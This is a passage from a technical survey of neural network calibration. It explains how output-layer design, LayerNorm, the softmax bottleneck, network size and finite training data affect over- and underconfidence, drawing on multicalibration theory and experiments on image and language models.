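The right-hand side is positive, so larger logits would lower the log loss. Weight decay on the output layer therefore makes the model underconfident, with a calibration slope above 1. For example, λ = 0.001 and ‖w‖² = 50 give E[(y − f) · t] = 0.05. For scaling factors above 1, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the scaling factor is at most 0.44, so the best rescaling of the logits would lower the log loss by at least 0.05²/0.88, or about 0.003.

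A penalty on the absolute size of the weights has a similar effect. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* shows that if the penalty's coefficient is ε, the errors have a correlation of at most ε with each feature.

Many language models avoid this scaling problem because they are transformers, which normalize the features just before the output layer. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the features' mean, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each feature by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Without an output bias, doubling all the gains and offsets doubles every logit. If weight decay does not apply to the gains and offsets, the optimum again satisfies the scaling condition, even when weight decay applies to the output weights.

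Without a bias, a model's average prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose an event always has probability 0.9 and the only feature is 1 or −1 with equal chance. The best logistic regression without a bias has a weight of zero and always predicts 0.5. Temperature scaling cannot help because the logit is always 0. Adding a bias would lower the log loss from 0.693 to 0.325.

LayerNorm can provide the missing bias. Its centred values add up to zero before each is multiplied by a gain and given an offset, so dividing each feature by its gain and summing gives the same number for every input. Unless that number is zero, the output weights can use it as a constant. The LLaMA models use a variant called RMSNorm, which has neither the centring nor the offset (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*). In such a model, the average probability given to a token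 (a word or piece of a word) is certain to match the token's actual frequency only if some weighted sum of the features is constant for another reason.

Tied embeddings weaken the feature conditions. A language model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to compute output logits. This can save many parameters in a small model. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists three models with 1.7 billion parameters in which the output matrix makes up roughly 30% of the total. But changing a shared weight affects the loss through both uses, and only the sum of the two effects is zero at the optimum, so a token's errors can correlate with the features. A separate output bias still makes each token's average probability right, and free gains and offsets in the final normalization still keep temperature scaling from helping.

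*Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) adds a trained weighted sum of features to a fixed logit from another model and shows that the errors still become uncorrelated with the features in that sum. However, the errors may be correlated with the complete logit, because training cannot rescale the fixed part.

### Bends and corrections that depend on the input

Shifts and rescalings leave the shape of the calibration curve uncorrected. A map that bends at m chosen values c₁, …, c_m has the form

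t + a₁ · ReLU(t − c₁) + … + a_m · ReLU(t − c_m).

It needs m hidden units that take t as input, plus two more to pass t along, since t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Networks with connections that skip a layer do not need the two extra units.

The additional units must also come after the layer that computes t. In logistic regression, t is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a single hidden layer can create the bends. A network that already has a hidden layer may need another. For example, let t = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The points where t = 1 form a path with corners, and a correction that starts at t = 1 must bend along that path. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on along an entire straight line, so a finite number of extra units there can only approximate the correction.

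There are errors that no recalibration map can correct. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to half of group A and 0.1 to the other half, while the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. In group B, which is equally large, it gives the same predictions, but the true probabilities are 1 and 0. The model is overconfident in A and underconfident in B. It is perfectly calibrated across the two groups combined, so only a correction that depends on the group can help.

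A feature marking the group is not enough to remove these errors, because the average prediction in each group is already right. The correction has to multiply the logit by a different factor in each group. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of extra units needed for corrections that use both the input and the prediction. If a network with k units computes the correction, adding it to the original network takes k + 2 units, k for the correction itself and two to keep the result between 0 and 1. This assumes that the larger network may also have more layers.

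### Corrections to individual tokens

A language model has a separate logit for every token in its vocabulary, and its output matrix has one row per token and one column per feature. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* lists a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and a width of 2,560 features for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model released in 2026. A separate bias for each token could correct that token's average frequency, but a correction that changes with the context has to be made through the features. In this model, such corrections can move the logits in only 2,560 independent directions, about 1% of the total.

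*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows when this limit forces a model to give wrong probabilities. The logarithms of the true probabilities form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the number of rows needed to build all the others as weighted sums. If D is less than the rank minus 1, the model gives wrong probabilities in at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are. The 1 is subtracted because adding a constant to all the logits in a row doesn't change the probabilities but can change the rank by 1.

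The true table for natural language is unknown, so Yang and colleagues could only argue that its rank is high. As a test, they replaced the usual output with a weighted average of several softmax outputs, which is not subject to the rank limit. On a standard collection of news text, this reduced perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters, a drop of about 0.05 in log loss. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit on what language models can express in practice.

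The limit is less severe for the most likely token. With one feature and no biases, only the tokens with the largest and smallest weights can be the most likely. With two features, the tokens' weights can lie at different points on a circle. Pointing the feature vector at a token then makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the vector raises its probability from 1/V towards 1. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two features are enough to give the top token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size.

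The proof shows that a narrow model can have the right confidence, but minimizing log loss does not necessarily produce it. On the circle, raising one token's logit also raises its neighbours' logits, whether or not they are likely in that context. Log loss depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so a narrow model's optimum may include an error in the top token's probability if that reduces errors elsewhere.

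Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, estimated how wide the output should be. They froze several pretrained models and trained new output matrices of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Perplexity worsened noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. They also approximated tables of next-token probabilities estimated from short word sequences. Using 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, which became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. None of these experiments measured calibration.

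In the same paper, Godey and colleagues examined Pythia, a series of language models of different sizes. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss on text from the training collection rose late in training. They attribute this to the narrow output layer. But these networks had reached a lower loss earlier, so their final weights were not at the population optimum. Any miscalibration in them could be partly due to training not finding or keeping the best weights.

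Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer also makes those weights harder to find. Training adjusts the earlier layers using an error signal that passes back through the output matrix, and in five families of language models, 95–99% of the signal's size was lost on the way. They then trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output matrix. The model with a rank of 4,096 matched the final loss of the model with a rank of 32 after training on one sixteenth as much text. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) reports that restricting only the backward signal in small models raised the validation loss, but Murugan concludes that the experiments do not establish that the ordinary output layer is a harmful bottleneck. Whether or not it is, the output weights receive the complete error for every token, so the loss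 of signal does not directly affect the conditions on the features.

### Corrections inside trained language models

A transformer can easily use its final normalization to change its temperature from one input to the next. Suppose the feature vector before normalization has a part of length s that affects the logits and a perpendicular part of length a that the output matrix maps to almost nothing. Normalization divides both parts by a number proportional to √(s² + a²). Increasing a from 0 to s therefore divides every logit by about 1.41. The ranking of the tokens hardly changes, but the model becomes less confident.

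Stolfo and colleagues found individual neurons that work this way, called entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Small, roughly a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional hidden state have almost no effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. To test the mechanism, they replaced a neuron's activity with its average and measured the change in loss, once with the normalization scale free to change and once with it held fixed. The two measurements differed little for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the entropy neurons, about 80% of the effect on the loss depended on the normalization in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, and 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

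One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is strongest on repeated text. When the researchers gave the model 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, holding the neuron at its usual level during the copy reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. For repeated phrases in ordinary text, the reduction was up to 20%.

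Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the predictions towards or away from the overall token frequencies, and it uses only one direction of the output matrix because the logits always change in the same proportions. The experiments measured entropy and loss, not calibration error, so they show that the models have neurons that adjust confidence, but not how much those neurons improve calibration.

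Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured calibration after each layer by applying the output matrix to that layer's features, as if it were the last layer, and testing the resulting predictions on multiple-choice questions. In Phi-2, accuracy settled by about layer 26, while the expected calibration error (ECE) kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell towards the final layer. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B followed a similar pattern. Adding a vector based on the average change over Phi-2's last three layers lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy. A vector computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects, but it did not work in other models.

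The rise and fall in ECE could partly be an artefact of the method, because training never required the intermediate layers to produce usable probabilities through the output matrix. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used a variant of the method that fits a separate translation for each layer. Across 5 models and 12 datasets, the probability of the final answer changed from layer to layer in much the same way whether the model was certain or uncertain. This gives little support to the idea that uncertain answers go through a special correction phase.

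Joshi and colleagues also removed up to 15% of the output matrix's directions, choosing those to which it responds least, and saw only minor changes in ECE. Entropy neurons could still matter for calibration, because they work by lengthening the feature vector before normalization, and this removal leaves that length unchanged.

Later work suggests that further training can build on such mechanisms. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence as a digit, and the trained model gave low confidence for most of its wrong answers. The analysis suggests that the pretrained model already contained the relevant signal and that training mainly changed how the late layers turned it into a stated confidence.

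The evidence for small models is limited. GPT-2 Small, with about 124 million parameters, is the smallest model in which Stolfo and colleagues identified entropy neurons, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, is the smallest that Joshi and colleagues tested. The mechanism needs only one spare direction and a normalization layer, so it does not require a large network. But spare directions use a larger share of a narrow network's features, leaving fewer directions for distinguishing tokens. A dozen take up 1.6% of the 768 features in GPT-2 Small, but would take up more than 9% in a network with 128.

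## How adding units removes the error

A larger network can make corrections that a smaller one cannot, but the larger network with the lowest loss may use its extra units to distinguish more inputs and then need another correction. Błasiok and colleagues prove in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that large errors can remain at only a limited number of network sizes. Wherever one remains, a slightly larger network could correct it and reach a lower loss, and the loss cannot fall below zero.

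### Corrections and the loss curve

The theorem concerns networks of n ReLU units that output a probability f. A second network of k units, the auditor, receives the input together with f and returns a number c between −1 and 1. The auditor has found a predictable error if

β = E[c · (y − f)]

is not zero. The multicalibration error is the largest absolute value of β that any k-unit auditor can reach.

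An auditor that uses only the prediction and ignores the input tests for ordinary calibration. With ten units, such an auditor can approximate any test function in the smooth calibration error to within 1/18 (about 0.06) by joining ten points with straight lines. So if the multicalibration error is at most γ, the smooth calibration error is at most γ + 0.06. With 51 units, this bound falls to γ + 0.01.

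Other auditors can detect errors that cancel across groups. The earlier model predicts 0.9 or 0.1 in two equally large groups, where the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 in group A and 1 and 0 in group B. An auditor c that returns 1 where the prediction is too low and −1 where it is too high has β = 0.1. Adding βc to each prediction gives the true probabilities and lowers the expected squared loss by β², from 0.09 to 0.08.

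In general the loss falls by at least β², by the same algebra as for the smooth calibration error. The corrected model is a network of n + k + 2 units. Let L(n) be the lowest expected squared loss of any n-unit network, and suppose that training ended within ε of it. The corrected network's loss is then at most L(n) + ε − β², and it cannot be below L(n + k + 2). This gives

β² ≤ L(n) − L(n + k + 2) + ε.

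The multicalibration error is thus limited by how much k + 2 more units would reduce the loss. If adding them to a network of n units would barely reduce the loss, the multicalibration error is small, even if the network's predictions are far from the true probabilities.

### Counting the exceptional sizes

A network size is exceptional if adding k + 2 units would lower the best loss by more than α. At every other size, the multicalibration error is at most √(α + ε). By the theorem, there are at most (k + 2)/α exceptional sizes.

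With k = 10 and α = 0.01, we can sort the network sizes into twelve sequences: 0, 12, 24 and so on, then 1, 13, 25 and so on. Squared loss lies between 0 and 1, and the drops in loss from one size to the next within a sequence do not overlap, so they add up to at most 1. Each sequence therefore has at most 100 drops of more than 0.01. Across all twelve sequences, at most 1,200 sizes are followed by such a drop, and a perfectly trained network of any other size has an error of at most 0.1.

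The true number of exceptional sizes is smaller, because a single unit can output the constant 1/2, which has a squared loss of 0.25. The loss can therefore fall by at most 0.25 from n = 1 onwards, so there are at most 300 exceptional sizes.

The exceptional sizes lie where the loss curve is steep. Suppose, for example, that the best loss is 0.10 + 0.5/√n for networks of n ≥ 12 units. At n = 25, adding twelve units lowers the loss by 0.018, so the error is at most about 0.13. At n = 2,500, adding twelve units lowers it by 0.000024, so the error is at most about 0.005. In this example, no size above 39 is exceptional at α = 0.01.

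These figures are upper bounds, so a network of 25 units with this loss curve might have no calibration error at all. Decision trees can be perfectly calibrated even when their loss curve is steep. On the overlapping classes, the best one-question tree is already calibrated, although adding a second question would lower the log loss from 0.477 to 0.347. Small networks are at risk of large calibration error because their loss curves are often steep, but a steep curve does not guarantee a large error.

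Exceptional sizes can also occur among large networks. If the best loss stayed level up to 1,000 units and then dropped by 0.05 at 1,001, the ceiling would jump to 0.22 for the twelve sizes from 989 to 1,000. The ceiling would be near zero for much smaller networks in the range where the loss is level.

The ceiling also depends on how common a group is. If a group makes up a share P of the inputs and its average error is e, shifting its predictions by e lowers the squared loss by P · e². The average error is therefore at most √((α + ε)/P) for any group that a k-unit auditor can mark. With α = 0.01 and perfect training, the ceiling is 0.45 for a group that makes up 5% of the inputs. For a group that makes up 0.5%, it is above 1, the largest error possible, so it gives no guarantee. It also gives none, at any network size, for groups that can't be identified from the input.

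### The version for log loss

For log loss, the correction acts on the logit. It lowers the expected loss by at least 2β², and the larger network needs only k + 1 more units because a logit need not stay between 0 and 1. A constant prediction of 1/2 has a loss of ln 2, so the best loss can fall by at most ln 2 as the network grows, even though log loss has no upper limit. At most (k + 1) · ln 2/α sizes are therefore exceptional, and at all others the error is at most √((α + ε)/2). For a guarantee of 0.1 with ten-unit auditors, α can be 0.02, which makes at most 381 sizes exceptional.

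For the overlapping classes, a network whose only unit computes the logit is a logistic regression, and its best log loss is 0.424. A network with three units can compute the two-bend logit described earlier, which brings the loss as close to 0.347 as desired. The one-unit network has an ECE of 0.118, below its ceiling of √(0.078/2), or about 0.20.

The curve is flat from three units on, so only ε can keep the ceiling above zero. The earlier network with slope c = 10 has a loss about 0.02 above the minimum, so its ceiling is about 0.10. Its ECE is 0.017.

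### Exceptional sizes in a simpler family

The proof uses little about neural networks beyond the fact that one network can contain another. Błasiok and colleagues show that a proof using only this fact cannot give a much stronger result, because the exceptional sizes do occur in another family with the same property.

That family consists of juntas, which here are functions that read at most n bits of the input. Adding a correction that reads k bits gives a function that reads at most n + k bits, so the same argument allows up to k/α exceptional sizes. Suppose the task is to predict the majority vote of m random bits. A function that reads at most m − k of them leaves at least k unread. Its predictions are independent of the majority of any k unread bits, but the outcome depends on that majority. When k and m are odd, the correlation between that majority and the function's errors is more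 than (1/π) · √(k/m).

For ten-bit auditors and α = 0.01, the construction uses 91 bits. A function that reads 82 bits or fewer leaves at least nine unread, which is enough for a correlation just above 0.1, so it fails to meet the guarantee. The sizes from 0 to 82 are therefore all exceptional, which gives 83 exceptional sizes, compared with an upper limit of 1,000. In general, for k-bit auditors, the construction gives at least k/(6π²α) exceptional sizes.

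The best function of each size is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, because recalibrating a function of n bits gives another function of the same bits. Its errors appear only within groups defined using the bits it does not read. The lower bound therefore concerns errors within these groups and does not show that over- or underconfidence persists at many sizes.

The example also does not carry over to ReLU networks, because two units can compute the majority of any odd number of bits by adding the bits, subtracting a constant, and limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1. Networks may have far fewer exceptional sizes than the theorem allows, but proving this would require using a property specific to networks.

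### A price for each unit

Developers can avoid exceptional sizes by choosing the size and the weights together, so as to minimize

L(f) + α · n/(k + 2).

This is the same technique as the complexity penalty for ordinary calibration, and by the same argument, the chosen network's multicalibration error is at most √(α + ε), regardless of its size.

With k = 10 and α = 0.01, the penalty per unit is 1/1,200, and the chosen network has at most 1,200 units. On the made-up loss curve, it has 45. Adding 12 more would lower its loss by 0.0083, so its calibration error is at most 0.091.

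Błasiok and colleagues also point out that a size chosen at random from a wide range is unlikely to be exceptional. For example, at most 1% of the first 120,000 sizes are exceptional at these settings.

### Larger auditors and near-optimal prediction

The theorem does not determine which k to use. A larger auditor can detect more complicated errors, but the ceiling then depends on the loss over a longer stretch of the curve. The ceilings on the invented curve, with perfect training, are as follows.

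| Units in the network | Best loss | Ceiling, 10-unit auditor | Ceiling, 1,000-unit auditor | Ceiling, auditor of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.291 | 0.316 |
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.052 | 0.187 | 0.224 |
| 400 | 0.125 | 0.019 | 0.108 | 0.158 |
| 2,500 | 0.110 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.100 |

The last column is the square root of the gap between the network's loss and 0.10, the value the loss approaches as the network grows. If 0.10 is also the loss of the true probabilities, the column reflects an older argument for calibration, that a predictor with near-optimal loss must be close to calibrated. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) bounds the calibration error within groups in terms of the distance to the best possible loss, L*, which is the loss of a predictor that outputs the true probability for every combination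 of input and group.

For squared loss, L(f) − L* is the average squared difference between f and those true probabilities. Calibration error within groups is based on the average signed difference over all cases that share a group and a prediction. Positive and negative differences can cancel in that average, so the error is at most the average absolute difference, which is at most √(L(f) − L*). For log loss, the bound is √((L(f) − L*)/2). Liu and colleagues give a version with a factor of 4 in front that also covers other losses and a second measure of group differences.

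This bound can be very loose for a model that is far from the true probabilities. The one-question tree on the overlapping classes has a log loss 0.130 above the best possible, so the bound on its calibration error is 0.25, although the actual error is zero. The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues can guarantee a low calibration error even for a model with a high loss, because it depends only on whether a somewhat larger network would have a lower loss.

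For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the distance to L* into three parts: how far the trained model falls short of the best model in the family, how far that best model falls short of the best possible function of the input, and how much loss remains because the input lacks information about the group. Adding units can reduce only the second part. They also prove that the square root is unavoidable. In their construction, a model trained on N examples comes within a constant times 1/N of the best loss, but with constant probability its calibration error is at least a constant times 1/√N.

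They tested the link on census records of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When they restricted the model, either by removing features or by penalizing the weights more heavily, both the log loss and the difference between groups increased. Removing features takes away information as well as flexibility. They measured the difference between groups with the sufficiency gap, which is how much knowing the group changes the event rate among people with the same score. A model that is equally overconfident in every group can have a sufficiency gap of zero, so the experiment provides little evidence about overconfidence itself.

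### What training has to achieve

The shortfall ε can outweigh the benefit of adding units. On the invented curve, a network of 2,500 units has a ceiling on the error of 0.005 if training is perfect, but 0.10 if training stops 0.01 above the best loss. The theorem does not show that gradient descent, the usual training method, can get that close to the best loss. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that networks become fair merely because they minimize loss.

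In their paper on proper losses, Błasiok and colleagues give an informal reason to hope that deep networks will be calibrated. A simple change to a deep network's weights may be enough to recalibrate its output. If so, gradient descent would probably have already made any such change that lowered the loss.

The theorem is also about expected loss, whereas real training minimizes loss on a sample. For ordinary calibration, Futami and Nitanda (2025) prove in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* that the smooth calibration error on new data exceeds the error on the training set by at most an amount that grows with the flexibility of the family and shrinks with the size of the sample.

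Futami and Nitanda also show that gradient descent reaches a small error on the training set for wide networks with one hidden layer, assuming that a function related to the network can separate the two classes with a margin. Under this assumption, the average distance between predictions and outcomes becomes small. The smooth calibration error can't exceed this distance, so it is small too, and the result belongs to the near-optimal route. Futami and Nitanda call the separation requirement a strong assumption, and it fits poorly with problems like the overlapping classes, where no predictor can be right every time.

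Futami and Nitanda's result for boosted trees, which add many small trees one after another, does not require the margin. The smallest training error reached within T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The result requires trees whose depth is at least the number of input features, but they note that much shallower trees are often well calibrated in practice.

### Adding the corrections explicitly

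A developer can fit the correction as a separate step instead of enlarging the network and hoping that training finds it. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) adds many decision trees of depth two to a trained model. The trees split on the model's prediction and the groups to which the input belongs. They are fitted to minimize squared loss, so they serve the same purpose as the extra units.

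Jin and colleagues then measure how much a second round of trees would lower the loss. They prove that the multicalibration error is at most the square root of that amount plus the loss added by rounding the predictions to a finite set of values. When they predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, the first round lowered the squared loss from 0.1831 to 0.1432 and the second lowered it to 0.1431. Without the loss from rounding, this last drop of 0.0001 limits the multicalibration error to about 0.01.

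The second round did not lower the measured loss by more than 0.0001 on any of the six tasks. On images of skin lesions, it raised the loss by almost 0.002, which shows how imprecise such a measurement can be. A true reduction of that size would allow a calibration error of about 0.04.

The first round often reduced calibration error greatly. On the skin lesions, a smoothed version of ECE for the worst group fell from 0.291 to 0.089. But this does not prove that the original image network had too few units, because the trees also learned from data the network had not seen.

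Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, analyse a procedure that runs for many rounds. In each round, a new model receives the input and the previous prediction and replaces that prediction with a better one. The procedure stops when no available model can lower the squared loss by more than a set amount.

The guarantee depends on which corrections the new models can express. If they can add any multiple of any function b(x) in a given class to the prediction, the result is multiaccurate for that class. If they can also apply a correction only where the prediction falls in a chosen interval, the result is multicalibrated once its predictions are rounded. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that rounding is necessary in general, because without it calibration at each exact output value can be arbitrarily bad.

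The richer corrections make learning harder. The bounds on how much data is needed are not necessarily better than the 1/ε⁴ of standard methods, where ε is now the target error. However, the designer knows which corrections the family contains, which is an advantage over the theorem on network size.

### Group calibration in trained networks

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran the most extensive test of whether ordinary training produces multicalibration. They trained more than 1,000 models on five tabular datasets and ran correction algorithms on them more than 40,000 times. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups and recorded the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

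For small neural networks, the corrections lowered the worst group's error by at most 0.01 on three of the datasets, and the change on a fourth was not statistically significant. The only clear improvement was on a set of mortgage applications, where that error fell by 0.03 to 0.07.

On the fourth dataset, a survey of medical spending, the worst group's error without any correction was 0.086 for the neural network and 0.083 for logistic regression, so the hidden units brought no visible benefit. This is compatible with the theorem, which limits the error for most network sizes but does not require a smaller model to do worse.

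On images and text, however, a correction algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network that detects tumours in tissue images, and from 0.060 to 0.043 for DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, on a set of online comments. These measurements are stricter than the theorem in one respect, because they give every group equal weight and include groups that make up little more than 0.5% of the data. Correcting an average error of 0.1 in such a small group lowers the squared loss by only about 0.00005, so training may not correct it.

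Small groups do not explain all of the error, however. Hansen and colleagues also corrected DistilBERT with isotonic regression, a recalibration map that never reverses the order of two predictions. This lowered the worst group's error further, to 0.032, and the overall error from 0.021 to 0.005. DistilBERT has tens of millions of parameters, so the error is unlikely to come from having too few units to compute a function of one number. More likely, training on a limited sample had not reached the population optimum.

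## How finite training data reverses the effect of size

In theory, adding units to a network cannot raise the lowest expected loss it can reach, and at most sizes the network that reaches it has little calibration error. But in 2017 Guo and colleagues found that larger image classifiers were worse calibrated than smaller ones. Their networks minimized log loss on a limited set of training images rather than over the whole population. A network large enough to memorize its training set can keep lowering its training loss in ways that raise its loss on new images.

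### Larger classifiers in 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues checked whether this still held for the much larger networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared LeNet, a 5-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, in which some connections skip layers. They trained each network on 45,000 images.

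| On test images | LeNet, 5 layers | ResNet, 110 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 44.9% | 27.8% |
| ECE | 4.9% | 16.5% |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Log loss | 1.664 | 1.498 |
| Log loss after temperature scaling | 1.656 | 1.044 |

The ResNet was right far more often than LeNet, and its log loss was lower before correction. But dividing its logits by a single constant lowered its log loss by 0.454, compared with 0.008 for LeNet. Overconfidence therefore accounted for at least 30% of the ResNet's loss.

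LeNet and the ResNet differ in more than size, so Guo and colleagues also varied depth and width separately. They trained ResNets of different depths with 64 filters per layer, and 14-layer ResNets with different numbers of filters per layer. A filter is a small pattern detector that a layer applies across the whole image. In both series, ECE grew substantially with size, although even the smallest networks had some calibration error. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved that size caused the increase.

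In a similar 110-layer ResNet, a tenfold cut in the training step size at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training images) made test log loss and test error drop immediately. Test log loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The temperature that best corrected the probabilities also rose as training went on.

### Why the logits keep growing

If a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its logits raises the probability of every correct label and so lowers the training loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss closer and closer to zero, but it never reaches zero. On new data, the same doubling also makes the network more confident in its wrong predictions.

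If a yes-or-no classifier is right on all its training examples and on 88% of new ones, and its logits all have magnitude t, then its training loss is ln(1 + e^(−t)) and its test loss is ln(1 + e^(−t)) + 0.12t.

| Logit size | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.433 | 0.269 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.367 | 0.119 | 0.001 |
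| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.498 | 0.018 | 0.102 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.722 | 0.002 | 0.118 |

As training moves the classifier down the table, its logit size grows past about 2, where test loss is lowest. Its accuracy doesn't change, but its test ECE approaches the test error of 0.12, because a classifier that assigns probability 1 to every prediction is overconfident by exactly its error rate.

A network too small to fit all the training labels has less of this problem. Each training example it gets wrong adds more to the loss as the logits grow, so the training loss is lowest at some finite logit scale. If the network makes errors about as often on new data, that scale is also about right for that data.

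Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that growing logits can make a model's predicted probabilities inaccurate even when its family contains the true probabilities. The population optimum of such a family is perfectly calibrated. They studied logistic regression with at least as many input dimensions as training examples, on data whose labels are partly random. If gradient descent runs forever, the weights grow without limit, the expected log loss goes to infinity, and the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities stays above a positive constant.

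### The calibration generalization gap

Carrell and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data by training two copies of the same network to tell cars from trucks. The images came from CIFAR-5m, a collection of millions of artificial images made to resemble a standard set of photographs. One copy trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times, while the other trained on a million different images once each.

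The first copy was well calibrated for about its first 1,000 weight updates, with an ECE below 0.05 on both training and test images even while its test error was still above 20%. By update 992, its confidence was at least 0.9 on most images and it was becoming overconfident. By update 4,032, its training error and training ECE were close to zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error. The copy that received new images kept a test ECE of about 0.05 or less throughout.

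The second copy, which Carrell and colleagues call underparameterized, was no smaller than the first but had too many images to memorize. Its good calibration is evidence that a network can fail to fit all its data and still be calibrated, so limited capacity allows miscalibration but doesn't guarantee it. The experiment provides little evidence about networks too simple for their task, since this one could learn to tell cars from trucks quite well.

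The difference between training ECE and test ECE is the calibration generalization gap. In these experiments it was never larger than the ordinary generalization gap:

|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|

The inequality held throughout training for six kinds of image network. Carrell and colleagues found the same pattern with ten classes and 25,000 training images. They present the inequality as an observation, not a theorem, and expect exceptions.

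One special case is easy to prove. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, or underconfident at every level, its ECE is the absolute difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. If its average confidence is also the same on training and test data, its training and test ECEs can differ by no more than its training and test accuracies do. The classifier in the table meets both conditions, and its two ECEs never differ by more than 0.12.

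The inequality also means that a small training ECE doesn't always guarantee a small test ECE. If a network fits its training set perfectly, the inequality allows its test ECE to be as large as its test error. But a network with 30% error on both training and test images must have nearly the same ECE on both.

Training ECE is not always close to zero, however. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) followed a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Its training ECE started small, peaked partway through training and then fell. Once a network gets every training example right, its training ECE is the average amount by which its confidence falls short of 1, so larger logits are enough to remove it. With Muon, a training method that evens out the sizes of weight changes in different directions, the training ECE fell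 almost to zero while the test ECE stayed high.

The training method also affects calibration when size and data are fixed. Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with four methods, each for 10,000 steps. The test ECE was 0.081 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, 0.065 with Muon, 0.061 with AdamW and 0.020 with SAM, which favours weights whose loss changes little when they are slightly disturbed. Accuracy also ranged from 75% to 85%, so some networks had learned less than others in the same number of steps. Still, ECE differed fourfold between networks of identical size, which makes it risky to attribute miscalibration to size alone.

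### Overconfidence without memorization

A model can also be overconfident when it has far more training examples than weights. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression on data generated by a true logistic model. The model family contains the true probabilities, so its population optimum is perfectly calibrated. But they proved that the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence p above 0.5. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about C_p · d/n, where d is the number of weights, n is the number of examples and C_p is a positive number that depends on p and the true weights. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, no regularization, and large d and n with a small d/n.

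Random variation in the sample tends to make the fitted weight vector too long and turns it slightly away from the true direction. For example, if the true vector has length 1 and there are 100 weights and 10,000 examples, then to a first approximation the fitted vector is 3% too long and points 12 degrees off.

Because the direction is wrong, inputs with the same fitted logit t have different true logits, spread around 0.945t with a standard deviation of about 0.21. Averaging the sigmoid over these true logits gives the event's true frequency. When the model predicts 0.8, the event happens about 78.5% of the time, and when it predicts 0.9, about 88.7% of the time. Most of the error arises because the average true logit is lower than t. The spread adds a little because the sigmoid flattens at high logits, so a true logit below the average lowers the probability more than one equally far above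 the average raises it.

A model with 1,000 weights would need 100,000 examples to keep its overconfidence this small. Enlarging a model without adding data therefore makes it more overconfident, even if it cannot memorize anything. In simulations with 100 weights, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every ratio they tried, from 100 examples per weight to four, and the error grew as the ratio fell.

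When a model has few weights and a great deal of data, chance makes the fitted model overconfident or underconfident at a given p about equally often. Bai and colleagues also constructed a replacement for the sigmoid that makes the fitted model slightly underconfident, but in their simulation this happened only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

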